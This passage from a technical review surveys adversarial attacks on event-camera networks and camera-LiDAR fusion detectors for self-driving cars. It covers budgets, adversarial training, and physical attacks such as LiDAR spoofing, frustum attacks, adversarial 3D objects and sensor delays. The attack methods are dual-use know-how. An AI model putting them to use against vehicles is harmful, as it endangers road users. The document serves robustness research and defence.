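A timing change that leaves one monitor's spike counts the same can still alter the counts of a monitor with different time windows. If a second monitor counts spikes in bins 3–6 and 7–10, moving the spike from bin 5 to bin 7 changes its counts from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. In the experiments, shifted, narrower and randomly chosen windows all revealed changes that the original windows had missed.

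Adding monitors leaves the attacker less freedom. When a window has eight narrow bins, keeping its total fixed leaves seven of eight dimensions free, or 87.5%. Also keeping the totals fixed in two shifted sets of windows reduced this to 62.5%, and the attack's success rate against a convolutional spiking network fell from 74.9% to 37.2%. The GRU remained almost as vulnerable as before.

Yu and colleagues' retiming attack altered the monitor's counts, but the detector that Dipu and colleagues tested rarely caught it. Dipu and colleagues' own attack also changed the data after the camera had recorded it, so the results do not show that anyone could cause the same shifts by acting in front of the camera.

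### Which parts of PGD remained

The gradient attacks on binary grids kept PGD's basic loop of computing a gradient, changing the input and repeating, and they still depended on a surrogate when the target was a spiking network. They replaced PGD's small step in the value of each input. Liang and colleagues sampled whole spikes, SpikeFool rounded to whole spikes, and the Sparse Dynamic Attack tested spikes one by one. Yu and colleagues kept the sign step but applied it to the scores for possible moves.

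Projection is the part of PGD that changed most. In an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, clipping finds the nearest allowed input exactly. The retiming attack's projection always produces an allowed input, but it accepts moves one at a time, so an early move can block a better combination. The Sparse Dynamic Attack has no projection. It adds changes until it succeeds, then removes the ones it can. The windowed version of PGD is closest to the original because each window has a simple continuous projection, but it must then convert the result to whole events.

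The min-max objective carries over to event data unchanged, but the perturbation set is harder to choose than for images. For images, 8/255 means the same change in every paper that uses the same pixel scale. For event data, a budget of 4,000 can mean 4,000 changed entries or 4,000 moved spikes, and its effect depends on the number of bins and on whether the grid stores counts. Robust accuracies for event data are therefore comparable only when the budget, its unit, the number of bins and what the grid stores all match.

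## Sensor fusion: one attack budget for several sensors, 2019–2026

Event-camera researchers had trouble comparing moved spikes with deleted ones, even though both came from the same sensor. A self-driving car may combine a camera with a LiDAR scanner, so anyone testing it against an attack on both has to decide what change in brightness is equivalent to a given change in position, or find a way to avoid the comparison.

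### Where the sensors meet

When a pedestrian crosses the road 12 metres ahead, the camera records a group of pixels and the LiDAR records a cluster of points. A model can combine the pixels and points at three stages.

- Early fusion combines the raw data. The system projects the LiDAR points onto the image, so each of the pedestrian's pixels has a colour and a distance of about 12 metres, and one network processes everything.
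- Middle fusion runs one network on the image and another on the points. Later layers combine the features from both and produce a single detection.
- Late fusion runs two complete detectors and combines their answers. If the camera detector is 90% confident and the LiDAR detector 80%, a simple average gives 85%.

Papers use different names for the types of fusion. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) refers to data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion. Some papers use "late fusion" to mean combining features just before the final layers.

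An attack on one sensor can affect the result in all three designs. Under middle fusion, a combined feature might be c = w·a + v·b, where a comes from the camera and b from the LiDAR. If the attacker shifts a by Δ, c shifts by w·Δ even though b is unchanged, and this affects every later layer that uses c. Under late fusion, if the attack cuts the camera detector's confidence to 10% while the LiDAR detector's stays at 80%, the average falls to 45%, and a system that requires 50% misses the pedestrian.

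### Three perturbation sets

Let δ_C be the change to the camera image and δ_L the change to the LiDAR points. A tester can limit them in three ways.

| Perturbation set | Limit |
|---|---|
| one sensor only | ‖δ_C‖ ≤ ε and δ_L = 0, or ‖δ_L‖ ≤ γ and δ_C = 0 |
| separate budgets | ‖δ_C‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ_L‖ ≤ γ |
| joint budget | √(‖δ_C‖₂² + ‖δ_L‖₂²) ≤ ρ |

With the same ε and γ, separate budgets allow every single-sensor attack and many that change more than one sensor's input. Under a joint budget, a larger change to the camera image leaves less of the budget for changing the LiDAR data.

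PGD needs little change when the camera and LiDAR have separate budgets. One backward pass gives the gradient for both inputs. The attack then moves each input with its own step size and projects it onto its own ball. Projecting the inputs separately gives the exact nearest allowed pair, because the squared distance is the sum of a camera part and a LiDAR part, and neither limit affects the other.

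For example, if ε is 2 on the 0–255 scale and γ is 0.3 metres, and a step takes a pixel from 100 to 103 and a LiDAR coordinate from 12.0 to 12.2 metres, the projection returns the pixel to 102 and leaves the coordinate unchanged. If the tester uses centimetres instead, with a budget of 30 and a rescaled step size, the attack makes the same physical change. Separate budgets therefore solve the problem caused by using the same ε for every coordinate, but they don't establish that a change of two brightness levels is as difficult for an attacker as a change of 30 centimetres.

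### Why a joint budget depends on units

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of change to the camera input and by 2 for each metre of change to the LiDAR input. An ℓ2 attack steps along the gradient, (1, 2), because that direction raises the loss most for a step of length 1. If the tester measures LiDAR positions in centimetres, each centimetre of change raises the loss by only 0.02, so the attack steps along (1, 0.02) instead.

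| LiDAR unit | Camera change | LiDAR change | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| metre | 0.45 | 0.89 m | 2.24 |
| centimetre | 1.00 | 0.02 cm | 1.00 |

When the camera and LiDAR share one attack budget, the result depends on the units of the LiDAR coordinates. A budget of 1 lets a point move by a metre if the coordinates are in metres, but only by a centimetre if they are in centimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres therefore turns an attack that mostly moves the LiDAR points into one that barely moves them, although the model and the scene are the same. Raising the budget to 100 would restore the metre but also let the camera input change by 100 units.

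The tester can remove the dependence on units by dividing each change by a reference size:

(‖δ_C‖₂/s_C)² + (‖δ_L‖₂/s_L)² ≤ 1

With s_C = 2 camera units and s_L = 0.3 metres, the rescaled gradients are 2 for the camera and 0.6 for the LiDAR, so the attack favours the camera whether the tester uses metres or centimetres. Increasing s_L to 3 metres raises the LiDAR gradient to 6, and the attack then favours the LiDAR. The tester therefore still has to justify the reference sizes by what a real attacker could do.

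A shared ℓ∞ budget has the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) applied budgets of 2/255 to 8/255 to models that convert several kinds of data into one shared representation. One of them, UniBind, kept 13.70% accuracy on video at 8/255 but 0.00% on point clouds at 2/255. These tests attacked one kind of data at a time, so they don't measure the robustness of fusion. They also don't show that point clouds are inherently more fragile, because a budget for video is not comparable to one for point clouds.

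### When one sensor fails

Engineers often expect fusion to provide redundancy, since the LiDAR may still detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed with a linear model that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The quantity to predict is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

where only the camera measures z₁, only the LiDAR measures z₂, and both measure z₃. The model can put a weight g₁ on the camera's copy of z₃ and g₂ on the LiDAR's. Any split with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ is perfect on clean data, so training could settle on one that relies almost entirely on a single sensor.

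Suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4, and random noise with variance σ² is added to every value from one sensor. The expected squared error is (β₁² + g₁²)σ² if the noise is in the camera data and (β₂² + g₂²)σ² if it is in the LiDAR data.

| Split (g₁, g₂) | Camera noise | LiDAR noise |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 1σ² | 25σ² |
| (2, 2) | 5σ² | 13σ² |
| (3, 1) | 10σ² | 10σ² |

Training with noise in both sensors at once minimises the sum of the two errors and gives the even split. Kim and Ghosh instead proposed minimising the larger error, which gives (3, 1). They called this objective MAXSSN, for maximum single source noise.

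They tested it on AVOD, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR features to find cars in three dimensions, using the KITTI driving data set. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. Average precision (AP) measures how well it finds the objects without raising false alarms. Half of the training updates used clean data. For the other half, the algorithm added noise to each sensor's data in turn and updated the weights on whichever version had the higher loss. The table gives AP for cars that are moderately difficult to detect.

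| Training | Clean | Noise in the worse sensor | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 72.74% | 41.84% | 26.35% |
| noise in both sensors | 66.68% | 52.72% | 47.71% |
| MAXSSN | 67.10% | 62.14% | 55.41% |

MAXSSN did better even when both sensors were noisy. AVOD normally averages the camera and LiDAR features. Replacing that average with a layer that learned which features to mix raised the worst single-sensor score to 53.95% without any noise in training, though clean AP was only 67.69%.

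The noise had a standard deviation of 191 brightness levels for the camera and 0.15 for LiDAR coordinates, presumably in metres. Kim and Ghosh acknowledged that equal noise levels are hard to define for different sensors, but argued that the aim of balancing the sensors doesn't depend on the levels. Even if so, the result does depend on them, because with much weaker LiDAR noise the camera could become the worse sensor, and training would shift weight away from it.

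These experiments used random noise rather than attacks. In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh analysed a linear classifier under FGSM with the same ℓ∞ budget ε for both sensors. An attack lowers the correct label's lead by ε(|β₁| + |g₁|) if it targets the first sensor and by ε(|β₂| + |g₂|) if it targets the second. They concluded that adversarial training against both sensors at once is enough to protect against single-sensor attacks, provided neither sensor's own information is too dominant.

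The derivation supports the weaker claim that joint training may find the best split, but its objective does not favor that split over the others. With the same β values, an attack on both sensors does 8ε of damage for every split from (0, 4) to (4, 0). The splits differ when only one sensor is attacked. At the best split, (3, 1), an attack on either sensor alone does 4ε of damage, while at (0, 4) an attack on the LiDAR alone does 7ε.

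### Adversarial training on one sensor or both

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, tested adversarial training on real detectors. They built four versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws 2D boxes on images. One used only the camera, and one used only LiDAR data converted to a map of distances. The early-fusion version added the LiDAR maps to the image as extra channels. The "late" version extracted features from each sensor separately and joined them before the final layers, which is middle fusion in the terms above. They also tested AVOD.

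The attacks used ℓ∞ PGD with separate budgets for the image (ε, in brightness levels) and the LiDAR points (γ, in metres). The LiDAR attack moved the original points rather than editing the map. One version let the attacker change the entire input, while another allowed changes only inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do by altering a car. For training, Wang and colleagues used ε = 2 and γ = 0.3 (0.15 for AVOD).

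Without adversarial training, the fusion models were more accurate on clean data than the single-sensor models and more robust when the attack changed one sensor's input. On 202 test frames from Waymo, another driving data set, clean mean average precision (mAP, the average of AP over object classes) was 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the LiDAR alone. Early fusion was much more robust than late fusion to full-image attacks, but the two were close under the other attacks.

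Adversarial training on one sensor often made things worse:

- Training the early-fusion model against full-image attacks lowered its clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also did worse than before under full-image attacks, except at budgets so large that every model did badly. Late fusion did improve against these attacks.
- Training against full-LiDAR attacks made early fusion more robust to the same attacks. But when the attacker could move only points on cars, the original model beat all the adversarially trained ones.
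- Training against image attacks greatly reduced mAP under LiDAR attacks. The reverse effect was usually present but smaller.

The linear model suggests one reason for the harm to the other sensor. Training against camera attacks alone favours the split (0, 4), which minimises the damage an attacker can do through the camera. The model then relies more on the LiDAR, so a LiDAR attack does 7ε of damage instead of 4ε.

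Some of the harm is lower accuracy even without an attack. If a LiDAR attack lowered the mAP of both early-fusion models by 0.05, the original would score 0.311 and the image-trained one 0.150, although the attack did the same damage to each. The training method may also be partly responsible, because Wang and colleagues used FGSM with a random start to save time, and single-step training had already failed badly on CIFAR-10. But the same method made the camera-only model more robust at budgets up to about 5, so weak training attacks probably don't explain all of the harm.

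Training on both sensors at once worked better, but the gains were small. Early fusion now beat the original under full-image and full-LiDAR attacks, while late fusion was still worse than the original under image attacks. Restricting the training attacks to cars nearly always gave better results, even against attacks on the entire input. It also reduced clean accuracy less. In each pair of clean KITTI mAP scores below, the first is for training against attacks on the whole input and the second is for training against attacks on cars only.

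| Model | No adversarial training | Image | LiDAR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 / 0.441 | 0.398 / 0.412 | 0.424 / 0.446 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 / 0.422 | 0.403 / 0.417 | 0.405 / 0.428 |
| AVOD (cars only) | 0.744 | 0.685 / 0.709 | 0.653 / 0.699 | 0.672 / 0.713 |

In AVOD, by contrast, training on one sensor made that sensor slightly more robust, though it still weakened the other. AVOD was also far more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than the YOLO models. Wang and colleagues attributed this to its input, an overhead map of the scene that preserves the movement of each point, whereas the YOLO models' distance maps partly smooth out that movement. The YOLO models' resistance to LiDAR attacks may therefore come largely from preprocessing. On KITTI, the early-fusion model was extremely resistant to LiDAR attacks, apparently because it made little use of the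 LiDAR.

### Attacking through the camera alone

Cheng and colleagues asked whether an attacker could defeat recent fusion detectors through the camera, which usually contributes less than the LiDAR to 3D detection. They tested six fusion detectors and one camera-only detector on nuScenes, a driving data set with six cameras around the car. Their attack placed a printed-looking patch in the image and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The patch's pixels could take any value, so the attack was limited by the patch's area and position instead of by ε.

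The first step was to find where each detector was sensitive. An optimiser adjusted the pixel changes and a mask that set their strength at each position. The loss rewarded missed objects and penalised the mask, so the mask stayed strong only where changes did the most damage. The sensitive areas were mainly the objects in four fusion detectors and the camera-only detector, but covered the entire scene in the two BEVFusion detectors.

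Tests with two patches confirmed this. A 2 by 2.5 metre patch lay on the road seven metres ahead of the car and was meant to hide everything nearby. A patch one metre square, on the back of a vehicle, was meant to hide only that vehicle. The table shows mAP with and without the road patch, and the detector's confidence in the target vehicle with and without the vehicle patch.

| Detector | How it combines the sensors | Road patch, mAP | Vehicle patch, confidence |
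|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | features in a view from above | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | features in a view from above | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | features, by attention | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | features, by attention | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | features in a 3D grid | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | image features added to LiDAR points | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
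| BEVFormer | camera only | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The vehicle patch worked on every detector, and fusion gave only modest protection. Average confidence fell by 79% for the fusion detectors and by 90% for BEVFormer. The road patch hurt only the two BEVFusion detectors.

Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the network that processes the image. Both BEVFusion detectors used a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers can combine information from across the image. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer used a ResNet, whose small filters respond mostly to local detail. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This is good evidence that the image network matters, but they compared only the sensitivity maps and did not repeat the patch attack on the retrained model.

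Each attack also used a single driving scene, using the first half of the frames to make the patch and the second half to test it. The results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work on other roads.

With the patch on the road, the fused version of BEVFusion-PKU kept only 43% of its usual mAP. On nuScenes as a whole, a LiDAR-only version reached an mAP of 0.649, or 96% of the fused version's 0.679. The test sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model would have done better under this attack with LiDAR alone.

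### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training for raw camera and LiDAR data seems to have progressed slowly since 2020. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a 2022 adversarial-training method and a 2026 method that filters the input at inference time among the defences for fused 3D detectors.

The most relevant new training method applies to features instead of raw sensor data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, worked with models that combine data such as text, audio and video. They set the budget for each type of data m in proportion to the size of its features xₘ, and let the attacker divide a total strength λ among the types:

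‖δₘ‖ ≤ wₘ · λ · ‖xₘ‖, where the weights wₘ add up to 1.

This is a joint budget that doesn't depend on units. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, it rises by

λ · Σₘ wₘ · ‖∇ₘ‖ · ‖xₘ‖

where ∇ₘ is the gradient for that type of data. Multiplying all the features of one type by 100 divides its gradient by 100 and leaves the product unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use ‖∇ₘ‖ · ‖xₘ‖ as a measure of vulnerability. If it is 2 for the text and 1 for the audio, their attack starts from weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and a temperature setting then controls how strongly it concentrates on the text.

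Scaling the budget this way would not transfer directly to LiDAR coordinates, because their size depends on where the origin is. If the origin is at the scanner, a point 50 metres away would have ten times the budget of one 5 metres away.

Zhang and colleagues trained their defence, VARMAT, on single-step attacks and added a penalty on the gradient norm of each type of data. The most vulnerable types contribute most to the penalty, so training reduces their gradients the most. They left feature size out of the penalty because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero. They report robustness improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three data sets. Penalising gradients can also mask them, so attacks that use no gradients would be an important check.

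### When a second sensor helps

The evidence that redundant sensors improve robustness comes mainly from tests in which the attacker slightly changes one sensor's input and the fusion model is compared with a model that has only that sensor. The fusion models of Wang and colleagues did better in such tests. The comparison favours fusion because a camera-only model has no other input when someone attacks its camera.

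Fusion looks worse when the attacker can choose which sensor to attack, because the relevant score is then the model's score when its weaker sensor is attacked. The weaker sensor differs between models. In a simulated attack in *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), changing only the LiDAR data did more damage to BEVFusion, while changing only the camera image did more to DeepInteraction. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found camera attacks much more damaging than radar attacks. Fusion also looks worse when compared with the unattacked sensor alone, as with BEVFusion-PKU and its LiDAR.

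Training a model to handle missing sensors does not necessarily prepare it for attacks. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) trained a model on samples of which a quarter contained only camera data, a quarter only LiDAR data, and half both. This discourages the model from depending on one sensor. But a system can often detect that a failed sensor's data are missing, whereas an attacked sensor keeps delivering plausible data that lead to a wrong answer.

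With late fusion, the protection also depends on the attacker's goal. If the car responds whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, an attacker has to fool both detectors to hide a real pedestrian, but only one detector to create a false pedestrian. The reverse is true if the car responds only when both detectors agree. A system could treat disagreement as a warning, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, it would still have to decide which sensor to trust.

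## Physical attacks on LiDAR and fused sensors, 2019–2026

The PGD attacks on fusion models edit data after the sensors have recorded it. A roadside attacker can't do that, but can aim a laser at the scanner, put an object on the road or disturb the camera. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that norm balls describe real attackers poorly. LiDAR strengthens their case, because the way a scanner works rules out most of the changes PGD makes to a point cloud.

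### What a LiDAR measures

A LiDAR scanner fires laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and times the echoes. An echo after 133 nanoseconds, for example, means that the pulse hit something about 20 metres away. Each point in the cloud is therefore

x = r · u

where u is the direction of the beam, which the scanner sets, and r is the range, which it measures.

Changing the timing of an echo changes the measured range r, which moves the point along its beam. To move the point sideways, the attacker would need an echo from a direction in which the scanner fires no pulse. Beams separated by 0.2° are about 7 cm apart at 20 metres, so a point that PGD has shifted sideways by 3 cm lies where the scanner would normally record nothing. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gave this fixed spacing as a reason to doubt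 that arbitrary point movements are physically possible.

PGD could be limited to moving each point along its beam by using the gradient with respect to the range r, which is u · ∇ₓJ, where u is the beam's direction. Suppose the beam points straight ahead, u = (1, 0, 0), and the gradient at the point is (0.1, −2, 0) per metre. With a budget of 0.1 metres per coordinate, an ordinary sign step raises the loss by about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21, while a step along the beam raises it by only 0.01. A detector can therefore fail a standard PGD test because of movements that no LiDAR could record.

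Even the restricted version gives the attacker too much freedom, because it lets them set the range of every point in the scene. Real attackers can add false returns over a narrow angle, hide real returns, or place an object in the scene.

### Spoofed points, 2019–2020

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied false returns, which an attacker creates by firing timed laser pulses at the scanner. They tried to make the LiDAR detector in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, report a nonexistent obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Patterns from earlier spoofing work, such as a fake wall, never succeeded. A likely reason is that the false points covered a horizontal angle of only 8°, too narrow for a vehicle that close.

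They then measured which false points their equipment could produce and searched among those, with full access to the model. These measurements, rather than a norm, defined the perturbation set. Optimisation alone succeeded 30% of the time because it often got stuck in local optima. Adding a sampling step that covered the whole set raised the success rate to about 75%. PGD on image networks had reached a similar loss from almost any starting point, but this search evidently did not. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another from leaving a red light.

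Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, optimised 20 sets of false points against a newer version of Apollo. All 20 fooled it, but none fooled two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN.

Sun and colleagues also investigated why 60 false points were enough to fool Apollo when a real car at that distance should return about 2,000. They traced the weakness to how detectors handle occlusion. A car mostly hidden behind another returns few points, and detectors learn to recognise it from those few. But the detectors do not check whether anything is blocking the view, so they also report a car when the same few points appear on an open road.

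An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing anything about the model, by copying the point patterns of partly hidden cars. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time across all three detectors. PGD on the positions of existing points would not find this weakness, because it never adds a cluster of points to an empty stretch of road.

The first defence, CARLO, looks for points inside or behind a reported car, where a solid vehicle would have blocked the beams. It lowered the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. The second, SVF, is a redesigned detector that makes more use of the view from the scanner's position, and it lowered the rate to 2.3%. Both defences rely on a physical rule rather than adversarial training. The rule is hard to satisfy with the 200 or so points an attacker could inject, but the defences help only against false objects that break it.

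### One object in view of both sensors

A laser aimed at the LiDAR does not make a car appear in the camera image. In 2021, two groups looked for a single object that would mislead both sensors. Tu and colleagues pointed out that the earlier PGD attack on fusion by Wang, Wu and colleagues had changed the image and the LiDAR points independently, so together they might not match any possible scene.

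Tu and colleagues instead optimised the shape and colours of a virtual object on a car's roof, and simulated how it would appear to both sensors. The simulation was differentiable, so they could backpropagate from the detector to the object. They used PGD with an ℓ∞ limit on the object's vertices, which had to stay within a box 1.6 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. They optimised one object for all the vehicles in each data set (12,284 in KITTI and 77,818 in the larger XENITH).

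The target was MMF, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features. An attack succeeded if MMF failed to detect the car carrying the object or detected a vehicle that did not exist.

| Detector | Object optimised using | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.23% | 32.60% |
| Fused | nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Fused | LiDAR | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Fused | camera | 28.43% | 49.59% |
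| Fused | both | 34.68% | 49.76% |

Fusion made the LiDAR attack much weaker but also let the attacker target the camera. Tu and colleagues concluded that adding images makes a detector more vulnerable overall. The XENITH results support this, but on KITTI the fused and LiDAR-only detectors differ by only 1.5 points. Objects made on one data set and tested on the other succeeded 17% to 18% of the time, more often than random objects but far less often than on the data set they were made on.

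The false vehicles often appeared far from the object. A pixel gives a direction but no distance, so when MMF projects image features into three dimensions, the corrupted features spread along the line of sight.

Adversarial training cut this attack's success rate on XENITH from 49.76% to 14.97%. Optimising a new object for every training step would have taken too long, so Tu and colleagues kept one object throughout and updated it five times for each update of the detector. Adding feature denoising, which smooths the image network's internal features, lowered the success rate to 10.82%, close to the rate for a random object on the undefended detector. Average precision on clean data fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%.

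JPEG compression, a defence that removes fine detail from images, left the success rate at 49.60%. Tu and colleagues suggested that an object that must work from many viewpoints cannot depend on fine detail.

Training helped mainly by reducing missed vehicles. With denoising, the rate of missed vehicles fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, while the rate of attacks creating a false vehicle fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues attributed the remaining false vehicles partly to mismatches between pixels and LiDAR points, which training on adversarial examples does not correct. They also warned that the defence might not extend to other kinds of attack. The experiment was entirely simulated and left out shadows and reflective materials.

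In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects that a car's camera-LiDAR fusion system fails to detect, so that the car drives into them. They changed only the objects' shape, producing, for example, a traffic cone that looks slightly worn or broken. The attack required full knowledge of the fusion algorithm. LiDAR detectors often divide space into cells and count the points in each. These counts give no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth approximation of whether a point lies in a cell.

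In tests with three types of object, each in 100 KITTI scenes, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time against the fusion algorithms in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Objects made for one algorithm also worked against another about 75% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed their objects. One went undetected by a vehicle-mounted LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames. They tested both sensors together only in a miniature set-up, where the object went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is therefore more direct for LiDAR alone than for a full-size car with both sensors, but the results undermine the assumption that at least one sensor will be right.

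### The frustum attack

An attacker may not need to affect the camera. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, assumed an attacker who can inject up to 200 LiDAR points, cannot affect the camera and knows nothing about the detector. Ordinary spoofing succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion models because the false points did not match anything in the image.

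The frustum attack places false LiDAR points in line with a car detected in the camera image, but at the wrong distance. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away looks as wide in the image as an object 0.9 metres wide at 10 metres. The box around the car in the image therefore matches a region of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. False points at 10 metres inside this region are as consistent with the camera image as the real car is.

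Hallyburton and colleagues tested three LiDAR-only and five fusion algorithms in more than 75 million simulated attacks and found all eight significantly vulnerable. The attack could create a false vehicle, hide a real one or shift its reported position. The position can shift because some fusion models match each camera detection to exactly one 3D object, so the false object replaces the real one. A random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car, so the attacker does not need precise control of the laser.

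The attack also evaded existing spoofing defences. Hallyburton and colleagues attributed this to the attack keeping the data from the sensors consistent. Repeating the attack over many frames led Apollo into dangerous situations in simulation.

By the definitions used for digital attacks, this is a single-sensor attack, which is where fusion should help most. But a PGD test that moves each LiDAR point by at most 0.3 metres would not include it, because the false points can be 10 metres from the car they replace.

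### Delays between sensors

Genuine data can also mislead a fusion model if they arrive late. If a car is approaching at 10 metres per second, and the LiDAR data are one second old while the camera image is current, the two sensors place the car at positions 10 metres apart. The delayed scan differs greatly from the correct one, yet every point in it is real and lies on a valid beam.

In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) delayed the LiDAR data sent to BEVFusion by one second in a nuScenes driving scene. The detector misplaced some objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

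This experiment tested the effect of a delay added to recorded data, without attacking a sensor, and other detectors may be less sensitive to delay. Earlier studies of misalignment had mostly assumed delays under half a second, but attacks that slow the processing of camera or LiDAR data have in some cases caused delays of more than eight seconds. These attacks require much less precision than making a particular object appear to move or disappear.

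### Fixed corruptions of camera and radar

In a 2026 camera–radar study, Zhou and colleagues applied eight camera and three radar perturbations to nuScenes data, changing one sensor at a time. They used preset strengths and did not search for damaging changes. The camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. Some of these have plausible physical causes. For example, sound waves can disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the image. The radar perturbations gave points the wrong depth, added false points or removed real ones.

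The tests covered two object detectors and three depth-estimation models. The table shows results for the strongest vertical motion blur and the largest radar depth error (200%). Higher mAP and lower depth-estimation error are better.

| Model | Measure | Camera blur | Radar depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN | mAP | 0.473 → 0.354 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
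| RC-PDA | average depth error | 0.831 → 2.282 | 0.884 → 1.069 |
| Cam&mmWave | average depth error | 2.037 → 10.421 | 2.037 → 2.307 |
| DORN | average depth error | 2.384 → 10.325 | 2.258 → 2.637 |

Most of the unattacked scores differ between the two columns, so only the changes within a column are comparable. Blur lowered the detectors' mAP by about 25%, while the radar errors lowered it by 4% to 8%. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by only about 3%.

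These radar results do not show that radar is a secure sensor. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models rely mainly on the camera and filter out radar points that do not match it. Corrupting the radar therefore has little effect on the models' output. There is also no common scale for comparing the size of a strong blur with that of a 200% depth error.

A fixed corruption is also a weaker test than a search for the worst case, because it can easily miss a rare but damaging combination of changes. In the study, adding 10% false radar points slightly improved the mAP of both detectors, and an attacker would have avoided that change.

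If a model fails under a fixed corruption, an attacker can break it without gradients or knowledge of the model, so the camera results are good evidence of a weakness. Passing such a test is less informative, and the radar results are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

### From a wrong detection to a crash

Most of these success rates count individual frames or scenes, but a car acts on a sequence of frames. According to Zhang and colleagues, tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so hiding an object usually requires success in many consecutive frames. If an attack works on 90% of frames and failures are independent, it works on ten frames in a row only 35% of the time. Failures may not be independent, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

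A false or hidden object has to be close to the car's path to cause an immediate reaction, but nearby objects are harder to fake or hide because they return many points and fill much of the image. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes false echoes easier to reject.

Later stages of the driving software can remove an error or make it worse. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and may make no prediction for one that is barely moving, so a small position error for a parked car may have no effect. But in another demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, a nearby car's label switched to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the system to predict where the car would go.

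Researchers have tested the fusion stage least. Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review had been evaluated on a system with sensor fusion. The high success rates of the other 55 may therefore overstate the danger to cars that combine sensors.

### What a PGD score can predict

A perfect score under PGD would guarantee physical robustness only if the perturbation set included everything a physical attacker could do. Wang, Wu and colleagues allowed far less in training: changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel and 0.3 metres per LiDAR point. A rooftop object completely changes part of the image and adds LiDAR points. Spoofing also adds points, and a one-second delay in sensor data can misplace an oncoming car by 10 metres.

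A low score under PGD is also hard to interpret, because the attack may have moved points sideways in ways no LiDAR could record, or produced an image and a point cloud that could not come from the same scene.

PGD scores might still be useful if detectors that do better under PGD also tend to do better against physical attacks. The results above don't show whether they do, because the digital and physical scores come from different trained detectors. For example, Wang and colleagues attacked AVOD with PGD and trained versions of it to resist small changes, while Hallyburton and colleagues used a publicly released version for the frustum attack. Their results don't show whether the adversarially trained versions would have resisted false points at the wrong distance.

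Tu and colleagues measured a detector before and after adversarial training, but used the rooftop object both times. Their results show that PGD and adversarial training can work when the limits describe a physical object, but not whether training on small pixel and point changes would have helped. A direct test would train several detectors, some of them adversarially, attack each with digital PGD and with rooftop objects or spoofed points, and compare how the detectors rank under the two kinds of attack.
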